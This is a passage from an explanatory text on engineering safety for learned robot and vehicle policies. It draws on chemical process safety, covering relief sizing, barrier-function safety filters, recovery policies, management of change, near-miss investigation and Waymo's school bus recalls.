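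The setting mattered because a liquid under pressure boils at a higher temperature. The Board concluded that a disk set at 75 psig would probably have relieved the first reaction. The MCPD and the solvent would have boiled off through the vent, carrying away heat and unreacted material, and the mixture would not have become hot enough for the sodium to react with the solvent.

The disk opened at 400 psig, which was too late. The Board measured a pressure rise of more than 500 psi per second for the second reaction. At that rate, the pressure would go from 400 psig to the reactor's original design pressure of 1,200 psig in about 1.5 seconds. The Board thought it unlikely that a relief device of any size set at 400 psig could have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun.

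An engineer who gave this disk a failure probability of 0.01 in a LOPA table would have been badly wrong. The disk might have burst at its set pressure 99 times out of 100, but its probability of failing to protect the reactor from the second reaction was close to 1. Maddison's *Applications of Pressure Dewar Calorimetry in the Fine Chemicals Industry* explains that engineers have to identify the worst case and measure the runaway under those conditions before they can size a relief system. T2 had not made those measurements.

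### Hard limits and safety filters

The simplest protection for a learned policy is a hard limit on the machine's actuators, such as a speed cap in the motor electronics or a mechanical stop on a valve. It needs no model of the surroundings, and the policy cannot override it. Engineers still have to choose the limit carefully. Halving a robot's top speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter, but if the motors also do the braking, halving their torque doubles the distance.

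A fixed limit also doesn't adapt to the situation. Six metres per second may be fine in an empty hall but much too fast near a wall. A safety filter is a separate mechanism that checks each action against the current state and overrides any action that would lead to an unsafe state.

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter accepts an action $u$ only if

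$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\kappa\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. For the method to work, every safe state must have at least one action that meets the condition. If the policy's action fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

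Take a robot driving straight at a wall, $d$ metres away, at $v$ metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 3 m/s², so it needs $v^2/6$ metres to stop. A natural barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{6},\qquad \dot h=-v-\frac{v\,u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the robot's acceleration. With $\kappa=1$ per second, the condition becomes

$$u\ \le\ 3\left(\frac{h}{v}-1\right).$$

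The table shows what happens at 6 m/s if the policy keeps asking to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 14 m | 4 m/s² | Leaves the action alone |
| 10 m | 4 m | −1 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 6 m | 0 m | −3 m/s² | Brakes as hard as possible |

### When the filter and the policy share a mistake

The filter's braking figure of 3 m/s² probably came from the same source as the simulator's. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s². It then needs 9 metres to stop from 6 m/s. At 7 metres from the wall, the filter calculates $h=1$ and classes the state as safe, but even if the robot brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

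A policy trained with the same braking figure will also tend to brake too late, so the filter fails when it is needed. If wet floors occur in one run out of 100 and the policy and filter both fail on them, the robot crashes in about one run out of 100. An engineer who assumed the two failures were independent would calculate one in 10,000.

The filter should therefore get its numbers from a different source. The team could measure braking on the worst floor the robot will meet, or design the filter for a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². At that rate, the filter requires 12 metres to stop from 6 m/s, which is enough on the wet floor. The filter should also have its own distance sensor, just as a reactor's trip should have its own thermometer.

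*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports hardware tests of a learned barrier function on a wheeled robot, with ten runs per method among randomly placed obstacles. The value of $h$ sometimes dipped slightly below zero because of sensor noise and model errors, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that the mathematical guarantee for such a filter assumes static surroundings, an accurate model, and knowledge of the full state. Few robots outside a laboratory meet all three conditions.

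### Recovery policies

Some systems hand control to a second controller, called a recovery policy, instead of correcting individual actions. Its only task is to bring the machine back to a safe state, such as standing still.

*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used a recovery policy while a Go2, a newer relative of the Go1, adapted a simulation-trained policy to new conditions. If the robot tilted too far, the recovery policy took over and returned it to a stand. The researchers also restricted the adaptation to about 1 percent of the usual number of parameters. They counted falls and other mechanical failures during training and averaged the counts over four runs.

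| | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.25 | 69 |
| With recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| With recovery policy and restricted adaptation | 0 | 2 |

The recovery policy alone prevented only about half of the failures in trotting. For jumping, the paper gives 17.5 in one place and 27 in another. Daneshmand and colleagues don't say whether these counts come from simulation or the physical robot. They tested the method on hardware only for jumping. The robot's average reward rose from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, but with ordinary training and the same recovery policy, it levelled off near −15.

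People had to define the region in which the robot counted as safe. The researchers found that learning this region in simulation often didn't work, because the learned boundaries did not match the real robot's physics. A recovery policy that relied on a safe region learned in simulation would have the same errors as the main policy.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) tries to avoid this problem with a backup controller based on physical equations. Each time the controller takes over, it updates those equations from the latest sensor readings. It takes over at a boundary set inside the true safety limit, to allow for delays in calculation, communication and the motors. In tests on a physical four-legged robot, a policy trained in simulation with randomized friction and delays failed to keep the robot safe. With the backup, the robot stayed safe even when the researchers kicked it or dropped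 a weight of about 2 kg on its back. The paper also tested two earlier methods that assumed their backup controllers were safe. In a simulated landscape with patches of ice, one robot using these methods fell over and the other hit an obstacle.

### Tuned recipes and automated laboratories

Another approach, closer to inherently safer design, is to give the policy fewer ways to do harm. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, applied this approach to a reactor that makes a polymer. Their policy sets 14 numbers in a fixed three-phase recipe, such as how fast to increase the feed and what temperature to aim for, and ordinary controllers move the valves to carry out the recipe. An engineer can read the numbers and restrict each to a range that experts consider safe.

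The task limited the temperature the mixture would reach without any cooling, among other things, so the policy could not satisfy the limits by overcooling the mixture. Over 50 test batches, the tuned recipes broke no limits and finished more than an hour sooner on average than a hand-tuned recipe. The best policy that controlled the reactor directly broke a limit in 1.54 percent of states. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 of these direct policies, and only 58 completed every test batch.

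The hand-tuned recipe also broke no limits, so the gain over current practice was in speed. The researchers tested only in simulation and left trials on a real plant to future work. Even for the simulated reactor, 50 batches without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8 percent.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safety boundaries for automated chemistry laboratories, where an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. Before each step, the software simulates it and checks the whole predicted course against the safety limits. During the experiment, a barrier-function filter checks the commands, and the laboratory compares the result with the prediction.

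In the paper's main example, the AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan, and the planner changes it to drop-by-drop addition over 30 minutes. The paper gives no measured data for this example and reports no hardware experiment of its own. It analyses existing laboratory systems.

*Safe-SDL* describes its layers as independent, but the simulation and the filter could easily share a model of the reaction, and both need sensor readings. If someone had entered T2's recipe without knowing that sodium reacts with the solvent, both checks could have passed the recipe. The paper recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions until chemists have measured them. A pressure-relief device sized for the right case would work without the software.

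### Why a team should log every activation

These layers mainly limit harm. They do not repair the learned constraint, and they can hide its failures. Suppose a policy would violate its constraint in 5 percent of runs, and the filter stops 99 percent of these violations. The robot then violates the constraint in one run out of 2,000. A team that records only actual violations might conclude that the policy has learned the constraint well, although the policy fails in one run out of 20.

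The team can find this out by logging what the policy requested, what the filter did instead and the sensor readings at the time. HSE similarly says that a protection system should indicate when it has had to act. An engineer then has to investigate each activation, because the filter may have acted on a faulty sensor reading or because of an overcautious setting. A log with no activations is weak evidence if the filter has the same wrong model as the policy. On the wet floor, the filter would have detected nothing unusual until the robot was too close to stop.

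Chemical companies often neglect this step. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever trouble reaches one of the last two layers or someone finds a layer not working. They think a company should record 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, but estimate that the industry records about two.

### When overrides get in the way

A filter that keeps intervening can make a robot useless or create new dangers. A van that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind, and a robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. Chemical plants have the same problem. *Hazards Posed by Discharges from Emergency Pressure-Relief Systems*, a safety alert from the Chemical Safety Board, notes that relief systems release material that is often flammable or toxic. T2 ran the first step at 50 psig, so a modest upset could have burst a disk set at 75 psig and released hydrogen and hot vapour. Too many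 alarms can also overwhelm operators, who may then miss an important one.

Much of the disruption may come from crude filters. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter with a smoother barrier function made corrections that were on average 45 percent smaller than those of a comparison filter. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a Go2 robot that had to cross a 25 cm gap with a policy trained only to walk. In 1,000 simulated attempts, a filter that only avoided danger rarely got the robot across. A filter that also accounted for the crossing and the landing succeeded much more often, and the physical robot made the jump with it too.

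Engineers can also train the policy with the filter on, so that it learns to work within the filter's limits. *FAITH* (2026) reports that without this step, the policy did worse at its task and slightly worse on safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach if it is permissive enough, meaning that it does not block actions unnecessarily. In simulated tests, the filtered policies broke no limits during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

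The proof applies to a policy that runs through the same filter it trained with. Such a policy may have come to rely on the filter, so an engineer should not count the two as separate layers. The filter must also define safety correctly, and on hardware this makes it harder to keep the filter permissive. The braking filter built for 1.5 m/s² is safe on a wet floor, but on a dry floor it requires a braking distance of 12 metres when 6 would be enough. A sensor that measures the floor's grip would allow the robot to drive faster when the floor is dry, but the filter would then depend on that sensor.

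## Managing changes and warning signs after deployment

A braking filter designed for one floor may become unsafe once the tyres wear smooth or the robot moves to another building. Every test result applies to the machine, the software and the surroundings as they were on the day of the test. Chemical plants deal with this through management of change, which requires a review before anyone alters the process, and near-miss investigation, which looks for the causes of events that could have been much worse.

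### What counts as a change

In a chemical plant, a change is any alteration except a like-for-like replacement. Replacing a worn valve with the same model does not count, but fitting one that opens more slowly does. The US process safety rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, the company must consider the technical basis for it, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who has to approve it. The company must also train the affected workers before restarting the process.

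The rule leaves the choice of reviewers to the company. Typically, the engineer who wants the change describes it on a form, and people from production, maintenance and safety check it before a manager signs. The reviewers also decide which earlier tests no longer apply. A new solvent requires new calorimetry and adiabatic tests, because the mixture may react or boil differently. A larger batch of the same mixture requires a new heat balance and a new check on the pressure relief, but the old adiabatic data usually still apply. T2 enlarged its batches by a third without any recorded review.

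This routine can miss gradual deterioration because nobody proposes it as a change. Suppose a clean cooling jacket transfers 300 watts per square metre per kelvin, and a batch needs coolant 40 K colder than the mixture. If mineral scale reduces the transfer rate to 240, the same batch needs a difference of 50 K, which may be all the plant can provide. An engineer who records the temperature difference for every batch will see it rising long before it reaches that limit.

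### Which change calls for which test

A team with a deployed policy can decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or fouled equipment | A knee motor loses 10 percent of its torque | Compare the motor with the range used in training. If it is outside, repeat the simulated tests with the new value, then the restricted hardware trials |
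| New surroundings | A robot moves from dry indoor floors to a wet yard | Review the HAZOP for the yard, measure braking there, adjust the safety filter, then run restricted trials |
| New software | Engineers retrain the policy or replace the part that interprets camera images | Every stage from the simulators onward, counting clean runs from zero |
| Wider use | Higher speed, heavier loads, many more robots | Restricted trials in small steps of speed or load. For a larger fleet, recalculate how often failures will occur |

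The team has to schedule the measurements for the first row, for example once a month, because wear develops without warning. New software needs the most retesting, since any of the policy's behaviours may have changed.

Enlarging a fleet can make a tolerable failure rate intolerable, even if every robot is as safe as before. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs and one robot makes ten runs a day, the owner can expect a failure about every 2.7 years. With 1,000 such robots, the owner can expect one every day.

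### Letting the policy adapt on the robot

A team could let the policy keep learning instead of retesting a fixed policy as the machine ages. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using a KUKA LBR iiwa 14, a robot arm with seven joints. In the main experiment, the policy controlled two of the joints and had to move the end of the arm to a target. An attempt ended with a cost if either joint reached its permitted limit.

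The policy first learned to reach four targets in a simulator with heavily randomized joint properties and sensor noise. It then continued learning on the physical arm, one target at a time, with 100 attempts per target. Each attempt lasted at most ten seconds, so the 400 attempts took at most 67 minutes of movement. The researchers set the cost limit for this stage at a tenth of the limit in simulation, to discourage risky exploration.

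Their method also discourages the policy from forgetting what it learned in simulation. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the network's parameters, $\tilde\theta_i$ is its value at the end of simulation, and $F_i$ measures how strongly it influenced the policy's actions during simulation. With $\lambda=1$, changing a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty if $F_i$ is 4, but only 0.0002 if $F_i$ is 0.04. The policy therefore adapts mainly through parameters that had little influence on its actions in simulation.

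The researchers compared five strategies, with five random seeds for each.

| Strategy | Result on the arm |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | Reached joint limits on some targets |
| Adapt for reward only | Overshot targets, reached joint limits and did not recover |
| Adapt for reward only, with the penalty | The same |
| Adapt for reward and safety | Kept within the cost limit on average, but did worse on the other targets |
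| Adapt for reward and safety, with the penalty | Kept within the cost limit on average, and was the only strategy to improve the combined score over all targets |

Adapting for reward alone made the robot less safe than leaving the policy unchanged. Some of the safety improvement came from the robot moving more slowly near a target or staying away from it, because one joint would have been close to its limit there.

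In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a box without hitting its stand. The physical robot's success rate rose from 20 percent without adaptation to 60 percent with the full method, and the measured cost fell to zero. These round percentages suggest one test grasp per seed. If so, the robot went from one success in five to three in five, and chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about a quarter of the time.

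No equipment wore out during these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence that the method can cope with ageing. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any change in the robot stays within the range randomized in simulation, and their method cannot detect a change outside that range. Every adapted policy is also new software, so a team would have to freeze it periodically and retest it.

### Investigating near misses

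Some changes will get past any review, and a near miss may be the first sign of one. The US process safety rule requires a company to investigate every incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a hazardous chemical. The investigation must start within 48 hours, and the team must include someone who knows the process. The company must then write a report on the contributing causes, resolve the recommendations, and review the findings with the workers whose jobs they affect.

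The deadline matters because memories fade and computers overwrite old data. For a learned policy, near misses include human takeovers, safety-filter activations and limit violations that cause no damage. After each one, the team should immediately save the log and record the software version.

A chemist cannot rerun the same batch, but investigators of a learned policy can feed the logged sensor readings back into it and check that it gives the same command. They can then alter one reading at a time to find out what triggered the command. However, this replay does not show what would have happened if the policy had acted differently.

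A near miss on one robot is a warning about every robot running the same policy, so the investigation should end with a decision about the whole fleet, including whether to restrict its use until a fix is ready.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

In 2025 a software change led some of Waymo's driverless taxis to pass stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo described the cause in a recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published.

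Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a review of prediction quality alone could easily have missed the problem.

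Most of Waymo's fleet had the new software by mid-September. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then drove on too early. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

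In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. The company's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. After what the filing calls "successful validation", Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

The filing gives no details of the validation and no information on whether Waymo trained or tested this behaviour in simulation. NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for a description of any relevant simulations, but that letter contains only questions. In a separate investigation, into a Waymo car that struck a child in California, the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The school bus case is therefore evidence about managing software changes, but these filings do not show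 whether a sim-to-real gap contributed.

### Incidents after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo in November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five violations came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because installation took until 17 November.

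That explanation does not cover an incident on 1 December, which the district reported to Reuters, whose story the AI Incident Database reproduced. Four days later Waymo announced a recall but maintained that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The cars already had the fix, so the recall involved no further work on them.

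On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus, this time after a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

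The car was right to stop, but the remote worker's answer led it to drive on. Changing the car's priorities would not prevent this error. Waymo could require a second person to confirm such an answer, or have the car stay stopped while it detects a stop arm. Under a chemical plant's rules, a change to the remote worker's screen or instructions would also need a review, because it is a change of procedure.

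Another violation followed on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In its opening document, NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

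Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The query does not establish that the fix was inadequate, and the later incidents may have several causes. But failures continued in use after a fix that Waymo had judged sufficient.

### Counting violations that cause no crash

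Most incidents came after the fix, but they could still have become less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year later. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.5.

Even a weekly rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars encounter stopped buses. With 100 encounters a week in Austin, 1.5 violations would be a failure rate of 1.5 percent, and with 1,000 it would be 0.15 percent. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

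The count of violations is probably too low as well. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that districts without cameras on their buses would not record violations. Citations also miss some cases, such as Waymo's first known event.

Still, Waymo's record since March may reflect a real improvement. Suppose Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between March and the query, and the bus cameras were as reliable as before but recorded no violations. The rule of three would then put the 95 percent upper bound at 3/20, or 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that no citations means no violations, which only the district's records could confirm.

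Waymo also defends its safety with crash figures. In December 2025 it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have (Campus Safety Magazine, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*). It also reported a fivefold reduction in injury crashes overall (TechCrunch, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). By autumn 2026 it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

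These figures help in judging the cars' overall safety, but they could not have revealed the school bus problem, because none of the violations caused a crash. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports about two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026. Twenty-four violations without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 12 percent per violation.

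Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, since five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed on 12 January. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often people break this law, but the filing does not include the figures.

### The earliest warning signs

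Several signals could have revealed the fault, some much earlier than others.

| Signal | When it could first have appeared | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated school bus tests before release | Before 20 August 2025 | The tests must include cases where the car seems to be in the way |
| Log of cars that decide to make way while a stop arm is out | Within days of release | Someone must think of recording this combination |
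| Waymo's monitoring of cars on the road | 22 September | One event may look like an isolated mistake |
| Traffic citation | 25 September | Depends on cameras or police |
| Federal investigation | 17 October | Depended on a media report |
| Collision | None occurred | Somebody may get hurt |

Repeating the school bus tests would have been the best chance to catch the fault, because it could have kept the faulty software off the road. The tests would have needed realistic traffic, since with only one stationary bus in a car park, the software might never classify the car as blocking anyone.

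The log in the second row would probably have been the quickest signal after release. The car's decision to make way came before the violation, and the software could have counted such decisions in every city, with or without a camera present. A sharp rise just after an update would have suggested that the update was the cause. The filing does not show whether Waymo kept such a count.

Waymo's monitoring found a case within about a week of the wide release, before any citation. But the company took another 38 days to approve a fix and 18 more to finish installing it. A plant that followed the 48-hour rule would have started its investigation by 24 September, although one event might not have been enough to find the cause.

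Requests for remote help are another useful signal because they show when cars encounter something unfamiliar. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars requested confirmation from remote workers that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo told California's regulator that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., roughly five hours after the first outages. This signal works only when the car is unsure, so a car that wrongly determines it should make way for a bus may not send a request.

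### Restricting use until a fix works

A company can also reduce the risk before it has a fix by limiting where and when the machine runs. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they obeyed the law, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, withdrawing them could have made those streets more dangerous. But a pause of a few hours on school days would have prevented most of the violations.

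Waymo acted much faster on flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 cars and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix in May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

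The difficult decision is when to lift a restriction. Waymo limited freeway driving in the spring of 2026 after several cars drove into construction zones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, which is similar to the cause in the school bus case. In other cases, they may not have recognized the zone. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

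According to Rivers, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, then three times on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall in late November covered all 4,488 of its cars.

If Waymo returned to freeways with only a few cars at first, rare failures would take longer to appear. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. A tenth of the fleet with the same fault would have one about every 46 days, so Waymo would have to wait more than four months for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. It could learn faster by sending cars with human safety drivers to planned lane closures.
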